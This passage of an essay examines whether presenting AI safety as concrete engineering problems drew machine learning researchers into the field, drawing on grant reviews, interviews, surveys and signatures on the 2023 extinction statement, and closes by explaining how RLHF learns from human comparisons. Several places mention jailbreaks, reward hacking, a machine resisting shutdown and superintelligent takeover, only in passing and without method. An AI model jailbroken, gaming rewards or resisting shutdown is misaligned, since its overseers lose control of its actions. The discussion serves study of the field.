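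Hobbhahn's account is less rigorous than Gates's because he kept no systematic record of who heard which opening. He also thought the conversations had become much easier over three years, partly because he had become more experienced and more senior, and partly because AI had improved enough for people to picture the danger. Both projects predate ChatGPT, so researchers' reactions to talk of extinction have probably changed since.

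### From agreement to action

At the end of July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates wrote to 86 of the 97 researchers, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51 per cent) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is a high share for a single conversation with a stranger, and it counts against the idea that open talk of AGI simply drives researchers away. But Gates asked only whether there was an effect, not what it was. People who had accepted the alignment argument were less likely to report one (45 per cent) than everyone else (about 60 per cent), so some of the effects may have had little to do with becoming more worried.

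Only 12 of the 82 researchers, or 15 per cent, said the interview had led them to take a new action at work. Gates had asked 55 people during the interviews whether they would work on alignment. Of the 13 who expressed some interest, none later reported a new action. All 12 who did act had either said no or given no answer. With such small numbers this could be chance, but it suggests that a researcher's polite interest may be a weak sign of recruitment. Accepting the arguments didn't predict a lasting effect either. The best predictor was whether people said during the interview that they had changed their mind.

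When Gates asked researchers what would get them to work on alignment, they wanted to know about projects close to their existing interests and skills. Some of those who said no wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems. This is the strongest support in the interviews for the approach of "Concrete Problems", and it doesn't depend on hiding anything. A researcher who accepts an argument about extinction still needs a project to work on, and Gates concluded that recruiters should offer specific problems along with the argument.

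Hobbhahn reached a similar view after trying to persuade people to change fields. Even academics who agreed that AI safety was a very big problem, and knew how they could contribute, rarely changed what they did. They knew that they needed publications and that many colleagues did not consider the subject serious. Many preferred to make their existing research sound more like safety work, which Hobbhahn admitted he had done himself. He stopped trying to convince people and instead explained why some researchers were worried, then suggested work his listeners could do. He did know of a few people who had entered the field because of conversations with him.

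The non-profit Arkose later used much the same combination on a larger scale. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff held calls averaging 37 minutes with 311 machine learning professionals. They introduced catastrophic and existential risks openly, then discussed research directions related to the person's expertise and specific jobs or grants. Just over half of the participants gave feedback immediately afterwards, and 78 per cent of those, or about 40 per cent of everyone who had a call, said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. People may overestimate what they will do next when asked straight after a friendly call. The participants were also unusually willing to listen. Only 2.3 per cent of the people Arkose contacted responded, so the results are weak evidence of how the rest would have reacted to the same message.

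## Did the framing bring in researchers who would not have come otherwise?

A counterfactual recruit is a researcher who works on safety because of a given effort and would not have done so without it. It is fairly easy to find out how someone came to the work, because people enjoy talking about their careers, but much harder to know what they would have done otherwise, even for the person concerned. Someone who read "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016 and joined a safety team in 2017 might have joined one in 2018 anyway.

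The engineering framing could have attracted people who already worried about superintelligence but did not know what a programmer could do about it, as well as people who had no such worry but found the problems interesting. The worried people needed something practical to work on, and would hardly have minded if the list of problems had come with a chapter on extinction. Leaving extinction out could only have helped with unworried researchers, who might otherwise have stopped reading. If most of the people recruited were already worried, that would be a reason to offer concrete problems, but not a reason to leave out extinction as a strategy.

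### The review of the 2015 grants

The best-documented case is the set of 37 grants that followed the Puerto Rico conference. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assesses them about a year and a half after the projects began. By the institute's count, the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The grants therefore paid for a good deal of activity, but these figures don't show that they brought in new people, and the review doesn't give the number of grantees who were new to safety.

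It did sort many of the projects into groups, and for some groups it judged whether the work would have happened without the competition.

| Projects | Number | Would they have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | No judgement given |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Unlikely |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| People and organisations within effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely, in similar form |
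| A rationality training centre and its summer programme | 2 | No judgement given |

If the groups don't overlap, they cover 29 of the 37 projects. Open Philanthropy considered nine of the 37, about a quarter, unlikely to have gone ahead otherwise. Daniel Dewey, who was responsible for much of the sorting, had low confidence in it because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. He had also helped to run the competition before Open Philanthropy hired him, and the institute's staff reviewed the page before publication, so any bias probably favours the grants.

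Even if the judgement is right, it only covers projects, not whether researchers changed careers. A professor can complete a project that depended on a grant, then return to their old subject when the money runs out. Many of the projects had only about $60,000 a year, and Open Philanthropy noted with some surprise that this was less than the cost of one graduate student. The judgement also covers the effect of the whole competition, so it doesn't separate the effect of the framing from the effect of the money.

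Open Philanthropy had become more concerned that researchers would "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" while continuing with work they would have done anyway. The engineering framing makes this hard to prevent because it allows a good deal of ordinary machine learning research to pass as safety research.

One of the project summaries in Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* shows how hard it can be to tell whether a grant recruited a safety researcher or paid for existing research under a new name. The project was about program synthesis, in which software writes a program from a user's description, which may be just a few examples. Such software tends to be too literal. If asked for a word that starts with the letter "a", it might return just "a". The researchers proposed to use methods from linguistics to help the software infer what the user meant. This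 is a small and tractable version of Bostrom's problem of a machine that does what people said instead of what they wanted, but a specialist in programming languages could have sent the same proposal to any funder.

Conn noticed a similar overlap at the White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016. Researchers there insisted that people should discuss only short-term issues, but when they described their own research, they kept bringing up control, transparency and bias. Counting them as safety researchers would have made the field look larger without changing anyone's work.

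### What some of the grantees did next

Most of the grantees whose later work on safety is easiest to trace were not new to the subject. In its original account of the grants, Open Philanthropy singled out projects on learning human values led by Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano. All three continued to work on safety, but Russell had publicly supported Bostrom and helped to draft the 2015 research agenda before he won his grant, and Christiano was already writing about safety. Christiano later co-wrote "Concrete Problems" and an influential paper on learning from human preferences, and one of Anthropic's founders credits him with helping to devise the company's policy on when to pause for safety measures.

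AI Impacts, a project that studies when human-level AI might arrive, was also running before the competition. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) announced $8,700 from Bostrom's institute to last until September of that year, then $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute for another year. Together, the grants would pay for one part-time researcher. The second grant kept an existing project running but did not bring anyone over from mainstream machine learning.

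These people may not be typical of the whole group. Of the first eleven projects on the institute's list, six explicitly concern machines that match or surpass humans, and people who already had the larger worry were the most likely to propose such work. The other five include the program synthesis project and one on getting planning software to identify harmful side effects. A computer scientist who took up safety through a project like these and quietly stayed in the field would be harder to find ten years later than Russell or Christiano.

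About eight of the projects that eventually won grants were below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. A fairer test could have compared these teams with those that just missed out, by checking which were still working on safety five years later, but nobody appears to have done this. The teams would have been of similar quality and would all have seen the same call for proposals, so any difference would mostly have reflected the money. To measure the effect of the framing, the institute would have had to send different researchers differently worded calls.

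The clearest sign that the wording mattered comes from the US government. A programme director at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic computer science, contacted Russell partly because of the 2015 open letter. Russell argued for language like the institute's in an NSF call for proposals on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves, and the agency issued such a call. A researcher could have answered it, and so taken up a safety problem, without having heard of the Puerto Rico conference. It seems very unlikely that a government agency in 2016 would have borrowed from a letter about human extinction. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link between the grants and a military research programme on AI systems that explain their decisions, but had no specific evidence for one.

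### How people describe their own routes

In August 2016, two months after "Concrete Problems" came out, Amodei told Seth Baum in the interview Conn introduced that, since he had joined OpenAI, a number of people had said they wanted to work on these topics. Some were new to machine learning and others had been in the field for a while. The timing fits the idea that the paper attracted them. But Amodei had just moved to a new, well-funded laboratory where many people wanted jobs, and anyone who wanted one had good reason to tell him they shared his interests. He also didn't say how many of the people who expressed interest went on to do the work. In Gates's later follow-up, only about 15 per cent of the researchers said their interview had led them to take any new action at work.

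The most persuasive story comes from one of Anthropic's founders, who in 2016 had worked at start-ups, wanted to help with AI safety, and was "not great at math". Some advisers said that people had to be extremely good at decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to help. Others doubted that any dramatic AI was coming. After months of indecision, the founder wrote to people at OpenAI, who replied that an engineer could help with safety by doing engineering. The founder says this was basically the reason for joining OpenAI.

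This is close to ideal evidence for one half of the engineering framing. The founder had a motive, ran into an obstacle, and joined when somebody removed it. The founder had been considering another start-up and might plausibly have chosen that instead. But the founder was worried about AI before hearing from OpenAI, so talk of superintelligence would not have driven them away. The founder also joined because of a private message from a future employer, and doesn't mention having read the 2016 paper before deciding. The paper may have helped indirectly by making safety look like a subject on which a laboratory could employ engineers.

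Daniel Ziegler, another engineer, had a similar problem, which he described in *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast episode for people considering a move into AI safety engineering. Ziegler came to AI safety through effective altruism and began a doctorate in machine learning at Stanford, but went on leave after two weeks. He had no research idea that he expected to make much difference, and thought he would end up with small projects that "rhymed with AI safety". OpenAI's safety team already had a research programme, which used human feedback to train AI systems, and it needed people to build and test prototypes. Ziegler worked through a list of about fifty papers on deep reinforcement learning, reproduced a handful, and got a job there after about six weeks' preparation.

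Practical engineering work clearly suited Ziegler, and it may have saved him years. But Yudkowsky's institute also offered him a job, so he probably would have worked on safety even if nobody had presented it as ordinary machine learning, though he might have done a very different kind of research.

Catherine Olsson, who appeared on the same episode, is closer to the researcher who comes for the work. She left a doctorate in computational neuroscience at New York University because she found it solitary and slow, and expected to take a dull job in data science. Instead she wrote to Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whom she knew slightly from university, and learned that he was hiring software engineers. Deep learning was on the rise, and she wanted to join it for what she called "ordinary reasons of career prestige and high pay". She also had friends who were concerned about the long-term effects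 of AI, and she wanted to work where people discussed them. Open discussion was therefore part of the attraction, and nothing in her account suggests that she came because somebody had avoided the subject.

By 2018 Olsson was at Google Brain, where her team studied adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. She told Wiblin and Harris that researchers in this area agreed on their questions and tools, so there was "a crank to turn" and many people were turning it. Competent newcomers could contribute without having to invent a field. Amodei and Olah had hoped to create this kind of research area, but researchers were studying adversarial examples before "Concrete Problems" appeared, and many of them would have carried on without it. Olsson also thought that people who came to AI safety through books such as Bostrom's had started with abstractions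 far from the actual work, and she recommended that they get practical experience with machine learning.

It is difficult to find a researcher who publicly names the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems" as the reason for entering the field. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, a 2018 blog post, comes fairly close. It called for machine learning researchers to bridge the gap between philosophers and engineers, and argued that nobody had to get into "the philosophical and existential weeds" to see that AI posed risks. The post puts "Concrete Problems" first in a list of work that does this well. Its author understood the purpose of the approach and admired it, but does not describe changing careers because of the paper. There may be better examples that are hard to find, because people who move gradually from one technical problem to the next may never identify a single paper as the cause, and interviewers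 mostly seek out people with more dramatic stories.

### What else was drawing people in

Effective altruism's recruitment is much better documented. In 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a quarter named a university group, a fifth named the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and 12 per cent named an effective altruism conference. Thirty-seven people named Yudkowsky's writing and 12 named Bostrom's. "Concrete Problems" is not in the published table, which includes influences named by as few as five people.

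This counts against the view that talk of superintelligence recruited poorly, since it evidently worked on some people. But the survey could easily have missed anyone who came by a different route. A machine learning researcher who read "Concrete Problems", took up reward hacking, and never met an effective altruist was unlikely to receive the questionnaire. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) acknowledges this problem in a similar survey three years earlier, which selected for people involved in effective altruism and so drew respondents who were much more involved than those of the movement's general survey. Some of the 2023 respondents also did no technical work. Although the results show a lot about how the community worried about AI gains new members, they show very little about recruitment outside it.

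The individual histories in the same post have a similar bias, because the author chose people whose work she already admired and runs grants for recruitment herself. Marius Hobbhahn's history is still striking, because he advised others to open with a technical problem and leave extinction until later, but he entered the field himself after somebody handed him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. The book's explicit argument motivated him to study machine learning so that he could work on safety.

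Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community grows and spreads its ideas. They identified four main activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They introduce the paper with a hypothetical computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides to work on the risks from AI, and takes a job building language models. They say that many real careers have roughly followed this path. The student reads technical papers about making language models safer only after the group and the book have given them a reason to. On this account, the engineering work gives recruits something to do once they have already been persuaded to join.

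The effect of money is harder to separate from that of the framing, because the two usually arrived together. Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015) reports that applicants to the first competition asked for a total of about $100 million, many times what was available. Plenty of academics were thus willing to describe their research in terms of keeping AI beneficial, but we don't know how many would have done so without the prospect of funding. Much larger sums followed. In 2022 a fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX supported many projects in the field before FTX went bankrupt, and in 2025 Coefficient Giving's team for recruiting and training people gave away more than $150 million.

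The progress of AI itself also persuaded people. One of Anthropic's founders was a journalist who wrote a story about "Concrete Problems" and left journalism for AI the same year, but he gives a different reason for the move. He had been reading research papers at home and charting how quickly computers were improving at recognising images, and he concluded that "something completely crazy is happening". Another person in the Coefficient Giving histories, a Harvard student, had long thought superintelligence would be frightening but did not expect it in his lifetime. A reading group introduced him to others who were worried, and he became convinced that the problem was urgent as language models kept improving.

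*Building the field of AI safety*, which recommends recruitment and training as a career, attributes some of the field's growth to public interest in AI and much of it to deliberate efforts to bring people in. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has a good way to divide the credit. In many careers, the causes worked together. Effective altruism got Ziegler worried about AI, deep learning made the worry seem pressing, and a safety team had engineering work for him to do. If any one of these had been missing, he might not have ended up at OpenAI, so each could be credited with recruiting him.

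### Why growth cannot settle the question

The field has grown. In 2022, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* put the number of people working on technical AI safety at about 300, counted as full-time jobs, with another 100 in areas such as policy. By September 2025 the equivalent estimates were about 600 and 500. They cover only organisations known for safety work, so they leave out many university researchers, and they depend on guesses about how many employees at each organisation to include. The earlier estimate also put the number of technical researchers in 2016 at under 50, while the later one put it at over 100. There is therefore no reliable starting point for measuring how many people joined after "Concrete Problems".

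Even exact counts of researchers would not show how many the engineering framing brought in, because no one can observe how the field would have grown without the 2016 paper. Suppose a field grew from 100 people to 600. If it would have reached 550 without the framing, the framing added 50 people, but if it would have reached only 200, the framing added 400.

The timing of the field's growth is also slight evidence that the framing was not the main cause. An automated classification of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR found only nine on AI safety in 2019, or 0.3 per cent of those accepted. A doctoral student inspired by "Concrete Problems" in 2016 should have been able to publish something by then. The total was still only 48 in 2022. It then rose to 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025, and reached 999 in 2026 before that year's NeurIPS, or 8.3 per cent of accepted papers. The steep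 increase began about seven years after "Concrete Problems" and soon after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If the framing had been the main cause, the field should have grown faster before then.

The framing itself weakens that argument. The classifier was a language model that read only titles and abstracts, and it had separate categories for safety and general reliability. Amodei and Olah had encouraged people to write safety papers that looked like any other machine learning papers. Someone who followed their example in 2018 might have published on robustness to unfamiliar data without using the word "safety", and the classifier could well have put the paper under reliability. Such a count would therefore miss more of the framing's recruits the better the framing worked. Counts also depend heavily on the definition of safety research. Hendrycks counted about 2 per cent of papers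 at NeurIPS 2021 as safety research, while the automated count found 0.7 per cent across the three conferences that year.

Most of the recent growth has come from outside the organisations and funders that specialise in safety. In 2019 five of the nine safety papers had a known connection to one of them, but in 2026 only 150 of the 954 papers with accessible text did. This looks like success for someone who wanted safety to become a normal part of machine learning, but ChatGPT might have produced the same growth by itself, since anyone studying large language models after 2022 soon encountered safety problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Researchers who took up safety between 2016 and 2022 and had no connection to effective altruism would be the most informative people to ask, but nobody seems to have surveyed them.

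## Did researchers drawn in this way come to worry about catastrophe?

Supporters of the engineering framing hoped that researchers who started with problems such as misread stop signs would eventually take the risk of catastrophe seriously. Hendrycks expected work on existing risks to prepare the field for unfamiliar ones, and Amodei wanted work on short-term problems to connect to long-term ones. The best test would be to follow machine learning researchers from their first safety project onwards and ask them every few years how worried they were. Nobody appears to have done this, so the evidence comes from signatures on public statements, from what individuals have said about changing their minds, and from surveys that question different people each time.

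### How many of the 2015 grantees signed the extinction statement?

Comparing two public lists gives a rough check. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute named the lead investigators of the 37 teams that won grants after the Puerto Rico conference. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the names and jobs of people who had signed its statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Twelve of the 37 investigators, or 32 per cent, are listed as signatories: Paul Christiano, Vincent Conitzer, Owain Evans, Katja Grace, Ramana Kumar, André Platzer, Stuart Russell, Bart Selman, Jacob Steinhardt, Moshe Vardi, Michael Wellman and Brian Ziebart. The count covers only the several hundred names shown before the "Show More" button on the Center's page, so 12 is a minimum.

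Several of these people were already worried about catastrophe before they received grants. Russell, for example, already supported Bostrom, so his worry should not be credited to the grants. Thirteen of the 37 project descriptions mention machines that match or surpass humans, which helps to identify others like him. Four more investigators had already worked on the subject: Christiano and Steinhardt had written about AI safety, Evans worked at Bostrom's institute, and Kaj Sotala had co-written a survey of ways to deal with catastrophic risk from AGI.

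| Lead investigators in 2015 | Number | On the 2023 list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already working on or writing about very advanced AI | 17 | 7 | 41% |
| Everyone else | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| All | 37 | 12 | 32% |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Michael Wooldridge planned a code of ethics for AI research and Adrian Weller planned to study AI systems that police one another, but both mentioned superintelligence only in passing. Selman proposed to calculate how quickly machines could improve beyond human level, but he had also co-chaired the AAAI panel that was sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Moving all three to the second row would make it 6 out of 23, still about a quarter.

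Only the five signatories in the second row could support the hope. Ziebart's project dealt with systems that become overconfident when new data differ from their training data, a problem that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" later called distributional shift. Platzer wanted to prove that AI systems in cars and aircraft would behave safely. Wellman studied how trading algorithms might destabilise financial markets, and Conitzer wanted to build a system that makes plausible moral judgements. Vardi planned a meeting in Washington on AI and jobs, partly to counter what his proposal called "typically-alarmist and over-the-top" media accounts. Eight years later, all five signed a one-sentence statement about extinction.

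But a signature is a weak measure of what someone believes. The statement is about priority and gives no probability, so a person who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign it in good conscience. Worried people may also not sign. Bostrom and nine others in the first row of the table are not on the displayed list. Some people objected to the wording. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI who knew many of the signatories supported reducing any risk and offered to work on it personally, but thought such a sentence was bound to cause alarm unless its authors explained what they meant. The signatures are probably genuine, since Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says that the organisers verified them by email or personal contact.

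Some worried people may not have signed, so the five signatures in the second row could understate how many of the 20 were worried. Suppose that everyone in the first row was worried and that 41 per cent of worried people sign statements of this kind. Five signatures would then imply about 12 worried people (5 ÷ 0.41), or 61 per cent of the 20. This is probably too high, because some people in the first row had only proposed to study advanced AI and may not have feared it. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from about five to about 12, and the two lists can't narrow it further.

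They also can't show what caused the worry. Nobody asked the five in 2015 what they thought about extinction, so some may have been worried already. Others may have changed their minds because of ChatGPT. There is no comparison group either, and if a quarter of similar computer scientists without grants would also have signed, the grants made no difference to the total.

Signing the 2015 letter was a poor predictor of signing in 2023. Fourteen of the 37 investigators are among the prominent signatories of the 2015 letter, for which Russell and colleagues wrote the research agenda, and only six of those fourteen appear on the later list. Of the six, only Vardi comes from the second row of the table. Thomas Dietterich, Francesca Rossi, David Parkes and Daniel Weld signed the 2015 letter and took grants for work on more ordinary problems, but they are not on the displayed 2023 list. Weld is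 absent even though his project was about harmful side effects, another of the five "Concrete Problems", and he had been calling for safe autonomous agents since 1994.

### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, all signed the 2015 letter, but only Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement. Field notes that LeCun believes the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is effectively zero.

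Hinton had accepted an important part of Bostrom's argument long before. He attended the 2015 Royal Society meeting where Bostrom spoke, and told Khatchadourian that there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. He also expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. But he thought human-level AI would arrive no sooner than 2070, and he continued his research because he found the prospect of discovery "too sweet".

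In 2023, Hinton changed his estimate of when machines would become smarter than people. When he left Google that spring so that he could speak freely, he told *The New York Times* that he had thought such machines were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" and no longer thought so. He gave *MIT Technology Review* two reasons. Large language models had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, yet GPT-4 knew far more than any one person. Hinton had spent years trying to make computers learn more like brains, but he now suspected that their learning algorithm might already be better than the brain's. Digital systems could also run as thousands of identical copies and share whatever each copy learned, which people can't do.

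Bengio gives a similar account in essays he published on his website in 2023. He already knew the arguments about losing control of AI, including Russell's, but they had not seemed urgent because he expected human-level AI to take decades or longer. In the winter after ChatGPT's release, he realised that human-level AI could come much sooner. He also thinks he was slow to worry because researchers want to feel good about their work and so tend not to dwell on evidence that it might be dangerous. If he is right, a gentler presentation might not have helped, since he understood the arguments and still preferred not to think about them.

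Neither man credits a list of engineering problems with changing his mind. Both say that new models made them think advanced AI was closer, and the older argument was their reason for seeing this as bad news. People tend to remember a dramatic event such as the release of ChatGPT better than years of gradual influence, so earlier conversations with safety researchers may have mattered more than the two men recall. Both were also famous scientists late in their careers, so a doctoral student choosing a first research topic might respond quite differently.

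LeCun's case shows that seeing the new models was not enough by itself to make a researcher worry about catastrophe. He concluded that they lacked things that intelligence requires, such as an understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan. He also expects engineers to give future machines goals that keep them under control, and someone with these views need not become more worried as language models improve.

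### Researchers who worked on present failures

Other people on the 2023 list had worked on the kinds of failure the engineering framing emphasises. Ian Goodfellow did some of the best-known early research on adversarial examples. Sharon Li, a computer scientist at Wisconsin, studies how a model can recognise data unlike anything in its training. Aleksander Madry of MIT, who is not on the displayed list, became known for methods of defending classifiers against attack. In 2023 he joined OpenAI to lead a team assessing catastrophic risks from its models.

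The order of someone's publications can be misleading about when they began to worry, so these careers may only resemble the path that Hendrycks and Amodei hoped for. Hendrycks went into AI because he feared extinction, but he published on robustness for years before his organisation issued the extinction statement. Someone who saw only his list of papers would think he was a robustness researcher who gradually came to fear extinction. Madry's move shows that expertise in robustness is useful for work on catastrophic risk, which is part of what Amodei predicted, but it doesn't show that robustness research made Madry worry.

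People concerned with fairness and other social harms also signed. The Center for AI Safety lists Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI, and Thryn Shapira, who led work on AI ethics at Google Photos. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who had written on fairness in machine learning, signed too. She later distinguished a sudden "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms such as manipulation and insecurity weaken society until it can't recover from a shock. The accumulative account connects present harms to catastrophe without relying on Bostrom's argument.

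Some of the people who answered Field's survey held a similar view. One thought the main misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI, when it could come from slow damage such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Another was more worried about corporations using AI unethically than about "evil AI destroying humanity". Researchers like these may be very concerned about where AI is heading and still not support research on how to stop a machine from resisting shutdown. Whether they count as successes depends on whether the aim was to spread concern about catastrophe in general or about losing control of AI.

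Work on present harms can also make people hostile to the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of robotics at Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that AI posed many dangers but that there was "no existential threat or any evidence for one". He listed systems in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance that research had found inaccurate and prejudiced against people of colour, and said that looking for risks that might never exist "distracts from the fundamental problems". Sharkey took these failures as evidence that people believed too much hype about AI, while a supporter of the engineering framing would see them as early signs of what a more powerful system might do. The failures fit both readings, so studying more of them won't necessarily bring the two sides together.

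Andrew Ng, who had made the Mars comparison in 2015, was not persuaded either. A week after the statement, he wrote in *Existential Risk?*, a letter in his company's newsletter, that scientists he really respected had signed it, but that he didn't "get it". He found their scenarios too vague to evaluate. By 2023 researchers had produced years of concrete work on AI safety, and he could regard all of it as sensible engineering without finding the case that AI might cause extinction any clearer.

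### What authors told AI Impacts

Prominent people are a small and unusual sample. AI Impacts, for which Grace announced a grant in 2015, has run several much larger surveys of people who publish at leading machine learning conferences. It asked them to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to assign probabilities to five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (such as human extinction). It also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research.

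| Year | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Wanted more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | Just under half |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |

Support for safety research rose by about 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, while the typical estimate of the danger stayed the same. This is roughly what one would expect if the engineering framing had made the research respectable without making researchers more afraid. Researchers could support safety research without fearing catastrophe, because the survey's definition included making models easier to interpret as well as studying existential risk. Progress in AI could also explain the increase, since language models had improved enormously since 2016, but ChatGPT could not, because it came out after the 2022 survey had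 finished.

Researchers became more receptive to the larger argument. AI Impacts showed some of them a passage by Russell explaining how a system that optimises a badly chosen objective can produce very undesirable results. In 2016, 39 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and in 2022 and 2023 more than half did. But in 2023 they didn't generally think working on it was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Similarly, the academics Hobbhahn spoke to agreed that safety mattered but then continued with their existing research.

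The later surveys also show that shorter timelines don't always make researchers more worried. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change. Hinton and Bengio became much more worried when they decided AGI was closer, but the typical researcher surveyed apparently did not.

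Respondents to the AI Impacts survey also disagreed widely around the median of 5 per cent. According to Field's summary, roughly 40 per cent of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 per cent. Some respondents would count as very worried by any ordinary standard, while others put the chance at or near zero.

The comparison between years has weaknesses. Each survey reached mostly different people, and the field grew so quickly that many authors in 2023 had been students in 2016. The average could therefore change because new people entered the field with different views, even if nobody changed their mind. More than three-quarters of those invited each time did not respond, and people interested in the future of AI may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts also didn't ask whether people had worked on robustness, reward hacking or anything else that "Concrete Problems"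 recommended, so the surveys can't separate people whom the engineering framing reached from everyone else.

### Does knowing about AI safety make researchers worry?

Field came closer to answering the question by asking participants both how worried they were and how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety. About two-thirds of the participants were academic researchers, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. One-third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The same was true of 58 per cent for scalable oversight and 63 per cent for instrumental convergence.

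Scalable oversight is the most relevant of these ideas, because it was one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems". Eight years after that paper, most of the academics in Field's sample barely recognised the term. Those who knew it were less confident that people could control AI. Only 15 per cent of them agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the others. Among people who knew about instrumental convergence, 29 per cent thought that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, also compared with 41 per cent of the others.

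Field concludes that some scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, getting more engineers to work on scalable oversight should lead more of them to worry about catastrophe. But the relationship is weak. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risk is overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. Most people (77 per cent) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and familiarity with safety terms had almost no relationship with whether they agreed (correlations were between −0.06 and 0.09). Field also marks some correlations as weak as 0.12 as statistically significant, although one of 0.14 is not significant according to an appendix to the same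 paper.

Even a strong correlation would not show that learning about AI safety makes people worry. Someone who already fears AI has a reason to read about it and will pick up the vocabulary. Something else could also cause both the worry and the knowledge. For example, a student who joins an effective altruism group may hear there that AI is dangerous and learn what instrumental convergence means. If either explanation is right, teaching the term to a sceptic would not make them worry.

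The make-up of the sample could account for much of the correlation too. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field carried out the study. They knew the terms better than anyone else and were much more worried. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risk was 1.6, compared with about 3.3 for academics and people in industry. Mixing two such groups creates a correlation even if familiarity makes no difference within either one:

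r = p(1 − p) × Δx × Δy ÷ (σx × σy)

Here p is the smaller group's share of the sample, Δx and Δy are the gaps between the groups' averages for familiarity and opinion, and σx and σy are the standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers vary. Field gives 0.09 for p, about −1.7 for Δy and 1.19 for σy, but shows familiarity by group only on a chart. If safety researchers scored two points higher on familiarity and the standard deviation was 1.3, the result is about −0.18, most of the −0.23 correlation that Field found. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show whether this is what happened, but Field doesn't report doing that.

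If anything, people who knew more about ordinary machine learning were less concerned. Those who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly specialised statistical tool, were more likely to say that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, with a correlation of 0.28. This correlation doesn't establish cause either, and the safety researchers, who knew less about this tool, may again account for some of it. But it fits poorly with the view that technical expertise leads people to worry about catastrophe without further argument.

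Only an experiment that changes what people know can show whether exposure causes concern. Field's reading experiment found no significant effect, but reading a short text for a few minutes is a poor test of the effect of spending years on reward hacking research, which is the kind of exposure Amodei and Hendrycks were counting on.

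## What happened when safety research proved commercially useful?

Practical research on safety could also lead to better products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with others, helped develop RLHF, partly out of concern about machines that pursue the wrong goal. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. People who shared that concern then began to argue whether the research had made AI safer or had mainly brought dangerous AI closer.

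### How a system learns from comparisons

Suppose a designer wants a simulated robot to do a backflip. It isn't clear how to write a reward function that turns the positions and speeds of the robot's joints into a score for how much the movement resembles a backflip. It would also be hard to demonstrate the movement with a robot's body. But almost anyone can watch two short clips and choose the one that looks more like a backflip.

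Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned such choices into a reward function. Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The system acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
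3. A separate neural network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions of reward to fit the person's choices.

The reward model saves human time. A reinforcement learning system may need thousands of hours of practice, and nobody could score all of it by hand. Once the reward model can predict what the person would choose, it can do the scoring.

To fit the reward model, researchers need a rule that connects scores to choices. If the model gives clip A a total reward of r_A and clip B a total of r_B, the rule is:

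P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

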